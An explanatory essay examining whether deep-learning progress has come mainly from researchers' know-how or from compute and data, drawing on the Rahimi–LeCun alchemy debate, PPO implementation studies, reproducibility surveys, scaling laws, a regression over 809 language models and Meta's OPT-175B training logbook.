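In December 2017, Ali Rahimi of Google accepted a prize at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, for an old paper he had written with Benjamin Recht. In his speech, he said that machine learning had become alchemy. Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi* (2017) recounts that he granted that alchemists had made real discoveries, such as ways of making glass and medicines. But he complained that researchers often did not know why their methods worked, even as those methods entered health care and public debate.

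Yann LeCun, who directed AI research at Facebook, replied the next day in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*. He called the comparison insulting and, more importantly, wrong. Engineers had built telescopes before anyone had a theory of optics, he wrote, and steam engines before thermodynamics. He also thought Rahimi's attitude was dangerous. Researchers had dropped neural networks for more than ten years, even though they worked well in practice, because nobody could prove that training them would succeed.

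Both men accepted that researchers could do more than they could explain, but they disagreed about what to do about it. Rahimi soon narrowed his request to "pedagogical nuggets", meaning simple experiments and theorems that people could teach. LeCun liked the idea but suspected that neural networks might not have simple theorems, just as some problems in physics have no neat solution. This matters for the people-driven view because the craft should become easier to learn from a book as researchers find teachable explanations, but if none exist, experience will stay valuable for longer. *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018), a blog post by an academic who teaches cryptography, compares deep learning with the early days of cryptography, which also relied on tricks before it had a theory.

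One of the speakers' own examples shows how hard diagnosis can be. To illustrate fragile training, the two prizewinners had described a network that broke after a small change in how the computer rounded numbers, and they presented this as a weakness of the method. Recht (2017) reported in *An Addendum to Alchemy* that a colleague had since traced the failure to a software bug. The change had rounded a setting of Adam, a popular method for adjusting parameters, from 0.999 to 1, which made the program divide by zero. Recht said their other examples still held. He also regretted that Rahimi had left out a line praising batch normalisation, a common form of rescaling that neither of them understood but which, the line said, "works amazingly well in practice".

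Rahimi returned to the subject in 2018 with suggestions for better practice, and Matthew Hutson covered the story for the magazine Science (*Google AI Expert*, Live Science). The best-known remark in Hutson's report came from François Chollet, then at Google, who said that people follow "cargo-cult practices" and rely on "folklore and magic spells" (quoted in Willison, 2018).

Folklore only partly supports the people-driven view. It passes from person to person, as know-how should, but some of it is false. The laser builders who wrongly believed that electrodes needed extremely precise machining had learned that from an expert. Some of an experienced researcher's habits may also do nothing, and nobody can tell which without experiments.

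### Two algorithms and nine details

Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, was well suited to such experiments. The program, called an agent, tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and changes its policy. The policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. In many standard tasks, the agent controls a simulated body and earns reward for moving forward without falling over.

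In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) ran one algorithm ten times on a simulated runner called HalfCheetah, changing only the random seed, the number from which the computer generates its random choices. They then averaged the runs in two groups of five. The averages differed so much that, by a standard statistical test, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large only about once in 600 times (p = 0.0016). A reader who saw the two curves would have concluded that they came from different algorithms. This shows only that such a split can happen, and most splits might be smaller. But *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) reports that every deep reinforcement learning paper Henderson's team reviewed had used five seeds or fewer.

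The team also compared three public versions of the same algorithm, using the same settings. On HalfCheetah, the versions scored 1,939, 834 and 205. The lowest scorer came first on another task, a one-legged hopper, so it was not simply a bad implementation. The size of the network could matter even more. One algorithm scored 2,790 on the hopper with two layers of 64 units, but only 61 with layers of 400 and 300 units. High scores could also mislead. A simulated swimmer could earn about 130 points by curling up and flailing, and its score graph looked like progress to anyone who hadn't watched the video.

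The two algorithms at the centre of the next study were trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), from 2015, and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), its 2017 successor. Both address the same difficulty. An agent's experience comes from its current policy, so it is a poor guide to a very different one, and a large change can wreck what the agent has learned. Both algorithms use the ratio

ratio = new probability of an action / old probability of that action

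and both use the action's advantage, which is how much better it turned out than expected. TRPO looks for the policy with the highest average value of ratio × advantage, subject to a strict limit on how far the new policy may differ from the old one overall. Enforcing that limit takes a lot of calculation.

PPO drops the strict limit and changes the objective instead. For each action, it computes ratio × advantage twice, once with the original ratio and once with the ratio clipped to a range such as 0.8 to 1.2, and uses the smaller result. Suppose the old policy chose a good action 10 per cent of the time. Raising this to 12 per cent gives a ratio of 1.2. Any further increase adds nothing to the objective, so there is no incentive to make it. Many researchers believed that this clipping explained why PPO outperformed TRPO.

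Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, tested that belief. In the code that OpenAI had released for PPO they found nine additions that the PPO paper barely described or left out altogether:

| Detail | What the code does |
|---|---|
| Value clipping | Limits how far the network that predicts future reward can change its predictions at once |
| Reward scaling | Divides rewards by a running measure of how much they vary |
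| Initialisation | Chooses starting values by a special ("orthogonal") scheme, with a different scale in each layer |
| Learning-rate annealing | Lowers the learning rate during training, on some tasks |
| Reward clipping | Cuts off extreme rewards |
| Observation normalisation | Rescales what the agent observes to average zero and vary by a standard amount |
| Observation clipping | Cuts off extreme observations |
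| Activation function | Uses a smooth S-shaped curve (tanh) inside the units |
| Gradient clipping | Shrinks any adjustment whose overall size exceeds 0.5 |

The team tested all sixteen combinations of the first four, using five seeds for each and searching for the best learning rate. Reward scaling, initialisation and learning-rate annealing each made a significant difference, and PPO needed them to reach its highest scores. The researchers lacked the computing power to test all 512 combinations of the nine, which was part of what stopped them from writing the craft down.

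They then ran each algorithm with and without the extra details, training at least 80 agents for each average below.

| | Walker | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the details | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without them | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO with the details | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| TRPO without them | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |

Before this study, people were in effect comparing the top row with the bottom one. When neither algorithm has the details, PPO's lead disappears on Walker and shrinks to about a fifth on Hopper and two-fifths on Humanoid. When both have them, TRPO clearly outperforms PPO on Humanoid. That comparison slightly favors TRPO, because Engstrom's team searched for the combination of details that suited it best and added one of their own, while PPO used OpenAI's standard set.

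The researchers also removed the clipping from PPO and kept the other details, again after a search for the best combination. This version beat PPO with clipping but without those details on all three tasks. It matched full PPO on Humanoid but scored only 2,867 on Walker, so *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* goes too far when it describes the two as indistinguishable. Clipping also failed to keep the ratios inside their range. Every ratio is 1 at the start of an update, so clipping has no effect on the first step, which can push ratios outside the range.

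So the published algorithm was an incomplete account of why the program worked, and the common explanation among experts was mostly wrong. Somebody who built PPO from its core algorithm alone would have scored 15 to 17 per cent lower on these tasks, a much milder loss than a laser that does not fire. Somebody who downloaded OpenAI's code would have had every detail without knowing, or needing to know, which ones mattered. Engstrom's team, at MIT and the investment firm Two Sigma, identified the details by reading that code and experimenting. Outsiders were therefore able to write up know-how that nobody had properly documented.

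### Rebuilding results with and without the code

PPO is only one case, and it became a popular one to study because its code was public. In *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, Raff (2019) set a stricter test by trying to implement 255 papers, published between 1984 and 2017, without looking at their authors' code, in case it filled gaps in the text. He also recorded features of each paper to study statistically what makes one reproducible. He considers releasing code welcome but insufficient, because a sound paper should let someone else rebuild the method independently.

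This is close to the ideal test of whether a written paper is enough. However, the sample was not random, because it consisted of papers Raff had attempted to implement, and he brought skill that a beginner with the same paper would not have.

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce thirty highly cited studies using whatever materials the original researchers had released. They dropped eight because the data or hardware was practically impossible to obtain. Of the remaining twenty-two, they fully or partly reproduced six of the seven that came with both code and data, and five of the fifteen with data alone.

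Those numbers are small, and researchers who release their code may also be more careful in other ways. But one finding helps separate kinds of know-how. As long as some of the code was available, its tidiness, documentation and even completeness made no difference, but poorly described data often led to failure. Even a rough program contains many of the choices that its writers forgot to mention, while a dataset doesn't show how somebody selected and cleaned it.

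### Learning from strangers

The strongest reason to doubt that deep learning depended on apprenticeship is how quickly newcomers joined. In 2014 Bengio planned to go from training four graduate students to fifteen. If all fifty experts had each trained fifteen, they would have produced 750 more experts in one round. Yet even if only one in a hundred of the people in Diffbot's 2018 count could train a network well, there were already 7,200 who could, and many of them must have learned from papers, courses and other people's code. Irpan, a researcher writing about the field's problems in 2018, listed open code, tutorials and better infrastructure as contributions that matter alongside papers.

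In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, the sociologists Koch and Peterson (2024) argue that the field could absorb so many people because it used benchmarks, which are shared datasets with an agreed way of scoring predictions. AI researchers of the 1960s and 1970s had argued about theories of intelligence, and funding collapsed in the 1980s when the results disappointed. The United States government then pushed the field towards measurable tasks. In their view, this let AI "rapidly integrate talent", because researchers could agree on what counted as progress without first settling deep theoretical disputes.

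Anyone can see whether a laser like the ones Collins studied works, and a benchmark gives AI research a similar advantage. Most of the field had dismissed the approach taken by Hinton's group, but the group's contest score in 2012 changed minds faster than more argument would have. Later researchers also benefited from this openness, because even a student with no connections could download the contest's photographs, run a published program, change one part and find out that evening whether the score had improved.

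Personal contact may still have mattered even though researchers shared tools. Thousands of competent people can enter a field through a benchmark without learning how its best researchers choose problems. By 2017, former students and postdoctoral researchers of Hinton's were running the AI laboratories at Apple, Facebook and OpenAI. That could be because of what they learned from him, because he attracted unusually able people, or because they started early.

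Benchmarks also have a drawback, which Koch and Peterson describe as a narrowing of the field around ever-larger deep learning models. Recht complained that experiment had come to mean beating benchmarks, or trying things until they worked. A stranger can tell from a higher score that a method is worth copying, but PPO shows that everyone can easily agree on the score and still be wrong about why the method achieved it.

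Courses now routinely teach what a newcomer might have picked up from a colleague in 2017. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* reports that Marcin Andrychowicz and colleagues trained 250,000 agents to find out which choices mattered. In 2022, another group listed 37 details that people need to reproduce PPO on Atari video games. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives students a table of such details with a reason for each.

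Implementations of an algorithm can still differ after its details have been written down. *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations* (2025) reports significant discrepancies between programs presented as implementations of the same algorithm, and even the high-performing versions of PPO differed significantly in nine games. Working code also does not guarantee a correct conclusion. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that machine-learning conferences still accept misleading and flawed studies, and they want a separate track for refutations.

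Across the field, *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) estimates that the reproducible share of experimental AI papers rose from 28 per cent in 2014 to 64 per cent in 2024. Gundersen's team had found success rates of 86 and 33 per cent in 22 reproduction attempts, and the estimate applies those rates according to whether each paper shared code and data, without rerunning the papers. The increase in sharing is better established. The proportion of papers using open datasets rose from 68 to 91 per cent, and the estimates imply that papers with both code and open data grew from about a tenth of the total to nearly two-thirds. A student starting in 2024 could therefore run far more of what she read than one starting in 2014, if she had the hardware.

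## The rival explanation from computing power and data, 2016 to 2026

Skeptics of the people-driven view think that a shortage of chips and training data, more than a lack of skill, keeps most laboratories from the frontier. Laboratories that copy published code still need chips to use it, and the leading companies rarely release the text they train on. The skeptics' case began with short historical essays and now includes statistics on hundreds of models.

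### Old algorithms and new datasets

In his 2016 Edge essay *Datasets Over Algorithms*, the scientist Alexander Wissner-Gross asked why AI had taken so long to arrive. For each of six famous advances, he worked out how old the main algorithm and the main dataset were at the time.

| Advance | Age of algorithm | Age of dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level recognition of spontaneous speech, 1994 | 10 years | 3 years |
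| Deep Blue beats Garry Kasparov at chess, 1997 | 14 years | 6 years |
| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation, 2005 | 17 years | Under 1 year |
| Watson wins the quiz show Jeopardy!, 2011 | 20 years | 1 year |
| Near-human object recognition, 2014 | 25 years | 4 years |
| Human-level play on 29 Atari games, 2015 | 23 years | 2 years |
| Average | About 18 years | Under 3 years |

Wissner-Gross suggested that the right algorithm often lies unused in the literature until somebody has a large, clean dataset to try it on. He called this a hypothesis, and his six cases can't support more than that. Nobody has counted the old algorithms that were tried on new datasets and produced no advance. Some of the datasets were also bound to be recent, since Google gathered its translation text in the year of the advance and IBM used a freshly updated copy of Wikipedia for Watson. The computers were probably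 recent too, but he did not compare their ages.

He also guessed that existing algorithms might be enough for machines to pass standardised exams within a few years, given the right training data. Language models later passed such exams, but they used the transformer, which Google researchers published a year after his essay. Even if he was right about the past, skilled people still had to build each dataset and choose which old algorithm to revive.

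### The bitter lesson and scaling laws

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made the best-known argument for computing power in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He looked back over seventy years of AI and concluded that general methods that make use of computation win in the end, "and by a large margin". He argued that researchers kept trying to build their own understanding of a subject into their programs. This helped at first and satisfied them, but progress then levelled off, and others overtook them with simpler methods and much faster computers.

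His examples were chess, the board game Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In the 1970s, the American defence research agency DARPA ran a speech-recognition competition. Entrants who used statistics and far more computation beat those who used knowledge of words, sounds and the human vocal tract.

Sutton and Wissner-Gross both used Deep Blue as evidence. Wissner-Gross emphasised its collection of 700,000 grandmaster games, while Sutton credited a massive search on special hardware. The same victory can be used to support either account, which is a weakness of arguing from famous cases.

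In his essay, Sutton objected to putting human knowledge of chess into chess programs. He did not claim that anyone with enough chips could do AI research, and people had to invent the two general methods he favoured, search and learning. The history he describes is evidence that research taste is unreliable, since whole communities of experts spent decades on approaches that lost. But a few researchers, such as Hinton with neural networks, backed the winning methods while they were unpopular, and their taste turned out to be very good.

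A year later, a team mostly at OpenAI put the case for scale into equations. They measured loss, which is low when a model gives high probability to the token that actually comes next. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss falls as a power law in model size, dataset size and training compute, with some trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. For model size, when neither data nor compute is short, the law has the form

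loss = (constant / number of parameters)^0.076

Doubling the number of parameters lowers the loss by about 5 per cent (a factor of 2^−0.076, or about 0.95). Within a wide range, details such as the number and width of a network's layers made very little difference.

Scaling laws helped companies with money, which could now estimate how much a larger training run would improve a model before paying for it. They also had less need for an expert with a feel for network shapes. However, a scaling law describes only how models built and trained in a particular way improve with more compute, and a better method has a different curve.

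Part of the original recipe was wrong. Kaplan's team advised increasing model size in proportion to compute^0.73 and data in proportion to compute^0.27 (*Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026). A laboratory with ten times the compute would train a model 5.4 times as large on 1.9 times as much text. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and data should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each for the same increase in compute. This rule is known as Chinchilla scaling, after the model they trained. Later researchers traced the error to small test models, some uncounted parameters and a fixed warm-up period at the start of training, according to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025).

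Some of the field's best-informed people published an inefficient recipe, and it went uncorrected for two years. The correction took both careful thought and many expensive training runs, so it is hard to credit the improvement to people or compute alone.

### Dividing up the performance of 809 models

The most direct test of compute against company know-how is the statistical study behind the developer effects described earlier. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, after correcting for lucky guesses, and fitted this equation:

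log-odds of score = constant + 0.789 × log₁₀(training compute) + period effect + developer effect + model remainder

The log-odds of a score *y* is the natural logarithm of *y* / (1 − *y*). It is 0 at 50 per cent and rises without limit as the score approaches 100 per cent, so it accounts for going from 90 to 95 per cent being harder than going from 50 to 55. The slope of 0.789 means that ten times the compute adds 0.789 to the log-odds.

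The period effect represents shared progress. To estimate it, the researchers split the data into three periods of roughly ten months and compared the later two with the earliest. For the developer effect, they compared each of ten major developers, as well as groups of other medium-sized and large developers, with a baseline of small developers.

Dividing any of these effects by the slope and raising 10 to the result converts it into an equivalent multiple of compute. For example, DeepSeek's developer effect is 0.282. Dividing by 0.789 gives 0.357, and 10^0.357 is about 2.3, so DeepSeek got as much from its compute as a typical small developer would have got from 2.3 times as much. Microsoft's effect is equivalent to 60.5 times the compute. The table applies several of the study's estimates to an imaginary model with a starting score of 50 per cent.

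| Change | Worth in compute | Added log-odds | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's developer effect | 2.3 times | 0.28 | 57% |
| Shared progress from first period to last | 7.5 times | 0.69 | 67% |
| Ten times the compute | 10 times | 0.79 | 69% |
| From an inefficient to an efficient model at the same company | 41 times | 1.27 | 78% |
| Microsoft's developer effect | 60.5 times | 1.41 | 80% |
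| Growth in compute at the frontier | About 5,000 times | 2.92 | 95% |

The last row compares the top-scoring models of the first and last periods, Meta's Llama 2 70B and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The score rose from 30.2 to 84.6 per cent, or 2.5 in log-odds. Extra compute contributed 2.9, more than the whole improvement. Shared progress added 0.7 and the change of developer 0.3, while GPT-4.5's inefficiency by OpenAI's standards subtracted 1.3. In the study's headline figures, compute accounts for 80 to 90 per cent of frontier performance, and its share of the top model's score rose from 77 to 88 per cent.

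Know-how matters much more further down the rankings. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson also looked for the smallest model from a major developer that could score at least 15 per cent. The compute needed fell by a factor of 50 between Google's Flan UL2 and Nvidia's Minitron 4B, and shared progress and developer effects contributed about equally to the fall. Across all 809 models, compute explains only 32 per cent of the variation in performance, developer effects explain 14 per cent, and nearly half is specific to individual models.

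How firm is the frontier result? Companies such as OpenAI do not publish their training compute, so the researchers used an outside website's estimates, which they admit are very uncertain. They repeated the analysis without them, which made DeepSeek-V3 the top model. Compute then contributed 1.5, still the largest item, although the scores imply a total rise of about 1.8, so compute no longer covers all of it. (The published breakdown for this check seems to contain an error, because its parts add up to only 1.2.)

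The slope also depends on which models are in the sample. Among the 61 larger models from major developers, it drops to 0.467. If that slope applied to the step from Llama 2 to GPT-4.5, compute would account for 1.7 of the 2.5 points. That is still most of the improvement, but it leaves about 0.8 points to other factors, much more than the steeper slope does.

The estimates are least reliable for the companies that matter most to the dispute. OpenAI's developer effect is worth about ten times the compute, but a rough 95 per cent interval runs from 0.2 times to more than 500 times. The estimates for Anthropic and xAI are nearly as uncertain, and DeepSeek's is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which is surprising for a company famous for catching up on a small budget. In the regression on larger models, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic rank highest instead of Microsoft. But if outsiders have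 underestimated how much compute those three used, the regression will overstate their skill.

### What a developer effect contains

The study lists better fine-tuning (further training that adapts a finished model) and "teacher models" among the possible sources of the developer effect of 60, so an effect that large is not necessarily evidence of remarkable researchers.

Microsoft's small Phi models learned largely from synthetic data, meaning text that other models wrote. A related technique is distillation, in which engineers train one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model called the teacher. A review for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 per cent of the training compute. That 3 per cent excludes the compute used to train the teacher. A company that owns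 a strong large model can therefore appear very efficient at making small ones, when some of its apparent skill comes from compute it used earlier.

Developers can also tune a model to a test, which raises its score more than its general usefulness. When Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson repeated their analysis on a set of hard mathematics problems, the gap between efficient and inefficient models at the same company grew from 41-fold to 186-fold. They suspect that some developers targeted mathematics in particular. This need not be cheating, since customers want models that can do mathematics, but it makes a developer's advantage depend partly on the test used.

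Even the 41-fold gap is hard to explain with a simple people-driven view. It compares models at the 90th percentile with those at the 10th, after accounting for developer and release period. If a company's success came from its staff's fixed level of skill, its models should be more alike than that. But different teams may have built them for different purposes, and staff come and go. The study gives each company one developer effect for the whole period, so any change in its skill over time is counted in the remaining variation.

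Even if compute explains a large share of the differences in performance between frontier laboratories, researchers' skill could still be essential. If every laboratory already employs excellent researchers, skill will vary little between them and so explain little of the difference in their performance. Height, likewise, explains less about scoring among professional basketball players than it would in the general population. The sample includes no team that was given 5,000 times the compute without knowing how to use it, so it cannot show what compute achieves without skill.

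Some skilled work also shows up in the statistics as compute. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, Steven Byrnes imagines a company that uses 60 per cent of its chips' capacity. When it buys more chips, the connections between them become a bottleneck, and utilization falls to 40 per cent until engineers restore it to 60. An outsider would see more compute and no change in efficiency, even though the enlarged cluster would have done a third less useful work without the engineers.

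The study is also dated, since its data stop in March 2025. It leaves out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, because nobody had good figures for the compute they use while doing so. When the researchers added the ten reasoning models they had found, frontier progress depended less on scale, though scale was still the largest factor. The Epoch AI review notes that capabilities have since improved without much growth in training compute, and attributes this mainly to better data.

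### Where better algorithms came from

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how much less compute a new method needs to match an old one. Estimates of the yearly gain for language models range from 1.1 to 300 times. Epoch AI's reviewer guesses about 10 times, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. He also accepts a criticism of his earlier work, which assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given date and may have overstated the growth rate by a factor of up to nine.

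Gundlach and colleagues, including Thompson from the study of 809 models, tried to find the inventions behind an estimated 22,000-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They took a small modern transformer and removed or replaced one component at a time, such as the normalisation method or the learning-rate schedule. Most components improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. The gains also overlapped, so all the changes together improved efficiency 7.9 times, rather than the 21.7 times expected from multiplying the individual gains.

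They got a different answer when they varied the scale. The transformer replaced the LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time, and its advantage was larger for developers with more compute. It needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a fairly easy target for loss, and 29 times less to reach a harder target that took larger models.

Gundlach's team extended these curves to 2023 levels of compute and could account for a 3,360-fold gain. The switch from LSTMs to transformers contributed a factor of 352, and the move to Chinchilla scaling another 3.7. Together they make up 88 per cent of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Dividing them out leaves a factor of about 2.6 for everything else the team counted.

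The team extrapolated a long way, from LSTM experiments that used less than 10^17 operations to about 10^23. They also didn't test improvements in data, or in the training that follows the main run. And they could study only published inventions, so if laboratories keep their most useful tricks to themselves, the experiments will miss them.

If the result is broadly right, though, a few people did contribute far more than the rest, as the people-driven view holds. But everyone could read their ideas, and the developers with the most chips gained the most from them, so the inventors' employers got no lasting advantage from the ideas alone. The finding also makes it harder to divide progress between algorithms and compute. A transformer trained with 1,000 times the compute improves partly because of the extra compute and partly because transformers make better use of it than LSTMs would.

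Better data may be as important as either. The Epoch AI review relies here on the researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that most so-called algorithmic progress is progress in data. Companies have moved from training on raw web pages to spending billions of dollars on text that they filter heavily or generate for training.

Byrnes tried a rough check using nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, on a set of knowledge and reasoning tasks. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000, while training nanochat cost $73, about 600 times less. He suggests that cheaper hardware might explain a factor of 6, better learning algorithms 5, engineering optimisations 2.5 and better data 8, which multiply to 600. Byrnes chose these guesses to fit the total, and he says he has never trained a language model. Still, they show that one can explain a large saving without assuming a long series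 of brilliant inventions.

Data is not an alternative to people in the way that chips are, because experts write some of the most valuable training material and somebody has to judge which text will improve a model. But crediting data for progress shifts attention from the people who invent algorithms to the much less famous people who prepare data.

### More researchers or more experiments

Suppose a laboratory has some money to spare and wants to make progress faster. Economists would ask how easily researchers and experiment compute can replace each other. A careful researcher can save compute by designing better experiments, and a laboratory with plenty of compute can try everything and think less. With equal weight on the two inputs, a standard formula for this is

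output = (½ × researchers^*r* + ½ × compute^*r*)^(1/*r*), where *r* = (σ − 1) / σ

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how strongly a laboratory shifts from one input to the other when their relative price changes. When σ is 1, the formula becomes √(researchers × compute). The table starts with both inputs and output equal to 1, then adds researchers while compute stays fixed.

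| Researchers | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.46 |
| 10 times | 1.82 | 3.16 | 4.33 |
| 100 times | 1.98 | 10 | 30.25 |
| No limit | 2 | No ceiling | No ceiling |

With an elasticity of 0.5 and compute held fixed, doubling the researchers raises output by a third, and no number of them can more than double it. Likewise, no amount of compute can more than double output without more researchers. A low elasticity therefore means that the scarcer input, whether researchers or compute, limits the laboratory's output. The elasticity hardly matters for a small change in staff, but it is decisive for a very large one.

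Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over those years, so if companies can easily substitute compute for researchers, they should have used much more compute per employee. They did, and the estimated elasticity was 2.58, which would mean that researchers and compute replace each other easily.

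But models were growing at the same time, and experiments may have to be large to yield useful information about large models. The pair therefore made a second estimate, using the number of experiments a company could run at close to frontier scale as the input. The elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

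So the answer goes from one extreme to the other depending on what counts as compute, and the data are too limited to choose between them. There are only 27 observations, one for each company in each year, and Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute. They assumed it was always a third of training compute, the ratio a news report gave for OpenAI in 2024. This amounts to assuming that the number of frontier-scale experiments never changed, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The first estimate is not secure either, because it fell from above 1 to 0.89 when they calculated the price of compute differently.

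The model also treats all staff as alike, although companies pay some researchers vastly more than others, so it can't show whether one exceptional person could do what ten ordinary ones cannot. Economists writing in autumn 2026 still leave open what limits AI progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists labour, experiment compute, training compute and data as possible bottlenecks, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) says only that experiment compute "could be" a strong complement to research labour. Both papers cite Whitfill and Wu.

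A thought experiment addresses the quality of researchers more directly. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland imagine two AI companies, NormalCorp and SlowCorp, with the same total compute. SlowCorp has a fifth of the staff, none of them better than NormalCorp's median researcher, and only a week to work, while NormalCorp has a year. Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would match SlowCorp's progress in a tenth of that year or less.

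If that seems right, compute cannot be the only thing that limits research. Greenblatt and Lifland then imagine a third company, AutomatedCorp, with 50 times as much time as NormalCorp, 50 times the staff and only world-class researchers. They argue that if losing time and talent would slow a laboratory so much, gaining them should speed it up a great deal. Greenblatt's best guess is a 20-fold speedup.

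The step from slower to faster is the doubtful one, and the two writers discuss several reasons why. A company that balances its spending well will already have about as many researchers as its chips can keep busy, so losing most of them would slow it greatly, but adding many more would help little. Greenblatt doubts that this matters much, because the compute available for AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012 without either compute or researchers becoming useless. One could reply that SlowCorp's staff would hardly complain about a shortage of chips, whereas real researchers often do. SlowCorp is also short of time, people and talent all at once, so the comparison does not show how much the lack of top researchers matters on its own.

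The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University surveyed AI researchers in the United States about what their work depended on, but it did so in mid-2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) reports that 90 per cent of respondents rated specialised knowledge, talent or skills as very or extremely important to their most significant project, while 52 per cent said the same of large amounts of compute. When asked what they would do first if their budget doubled, 52 per cent chose to hire researchers or engineers, and about a fifth chose to buy compute.

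The first question provides weak evidence, since few people would say that their best work took no particular skill. The budget question is more informative because it made people choose. However, the respondents were mostly academics. Only 120 of the 410 who finished were from industry, and fewer than 2 per cent of the roughly 31,000 people the organisers had identified took part. CSET concluded that governments could not treat compute as an all-purpose means of influencing AI progress. That seems fair for the field as a whole, since 43 per cent of respondents had never rejected a project for lack of compute.

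Respondents also expected compute to matter less in future. Fifty-nine per cent strongly agreed that it had driven the past decade's progress, and 40 per cent that it would drive the next decade's. For better algorithms, the figure rose from 31 to 53 per cent. If Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson are right that compute's share has grown, the first few years did not bear out this expectation at the frontier. The respondents who already used the most compute, and whose work most resembled that of a frontier laboratory, were more worried than the others about not having enough.

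## Training large models and rebuilding them elsewhere, 2020 to 2026

In May 2022, Meta released a language model called OPT-175B together with the team's logbook. The logbook gave outsiders an unusually full view of what people do during the months of training, which they could not get from statistics on compute and test scores. *Facebook Research's Metaseq Lab Notebook*, a post on a programming forum, describes it as 114 pages covering months of round-the-clock work by nine people. The model is long out of date, but teams training much larger ones still face most of the same problems.

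### What a large run demands

Before a training run starts, the team chooses its data mix, the proportions of web pages, books, computer code and other text that the model will learn from. More code usually makes a model better at programming but leaves less room for everything else, and nobody knows in advance how much will be lost. No formula gives the best mix, so teams train small models on several mixes and compare the results. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory, writes in Interconnects' *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)* that much of the most useful work is unglamorous, and data is his main example.

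Lambert gives figures for Tülu 3, a 2024 Ai2 project in post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant. His team ran about 80 per cent of its experiments on a model with 8 billion parameters, 19 per cent on one with 70 billion, and a handful on one with 405 billion. A small experiment typically used 8 or 32 chips for less than a day, while a large one used 256 chips for several days. A large experiment lasting three days therefore took as much chip time as at least 24 small ones. Over roughly four months, the team evaluated about 1,000 checkpoints, or saved copies of a model, including some made by competitors.

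Lambert found that results from the small models carried over well to the larger ones. Mistakes are harder to correct in pretraining, the main training run, because a company makes only a few such runs a year and can't cheaply repeat one that goes wrong. A talk about OPT-175B at the engineering conference @Scale covered the limits of transferring results from small experiments. Ordinary bugs can also make trials misleading. According to the course notes *Infrastructure and platforms for training*, Meta's team wasted some of its early tuning runs because of a bug in the code that splits a model across several chips.

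Sometimes a team skips most of the trials and changes many things at once in a big run. Engineers call this a "yolo run", from "you only live once". Lambert says managing these runs well is a coveted skill. It is probably the clearest use of research taste in large-scale training, since the team has to bet on a combination nobody has tested.

During a training run, the loss should fall fairly steadily. Sometimes it jumps instead, and if it keeps climbing, further training only makes the model worse. Meta's paper *OPT* (2022) reports that the team settled on going back to an earlier checkpoint, lowering the learning rate and resuming training. Choosing the checkpoint took some judgement. The chips used a 16-bit number format that rounds very small values to zero, so the software multiplied the loss by a large factor before calculating adjustments to the model. The team noticed that this factor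 tended to collapse when the loss went wrong, and learned to restart from a point where the factor still looked healthy.

Hardware failures also interrupted the run, which used 992 chips, or 124 machines if each held the usual eight. Over two months, these failures led to at least 35 manual restarts, and the team replaced more than 100 machines. For each manual restart, people had to pause the run and test the machines to find the faulty ones. The team estimated that the software had restarted the run automatically at least 70 more times. *OPT-175B*, a technical note on the logbook, calculates that the job was running for only 52 to 59 per cent of the time.

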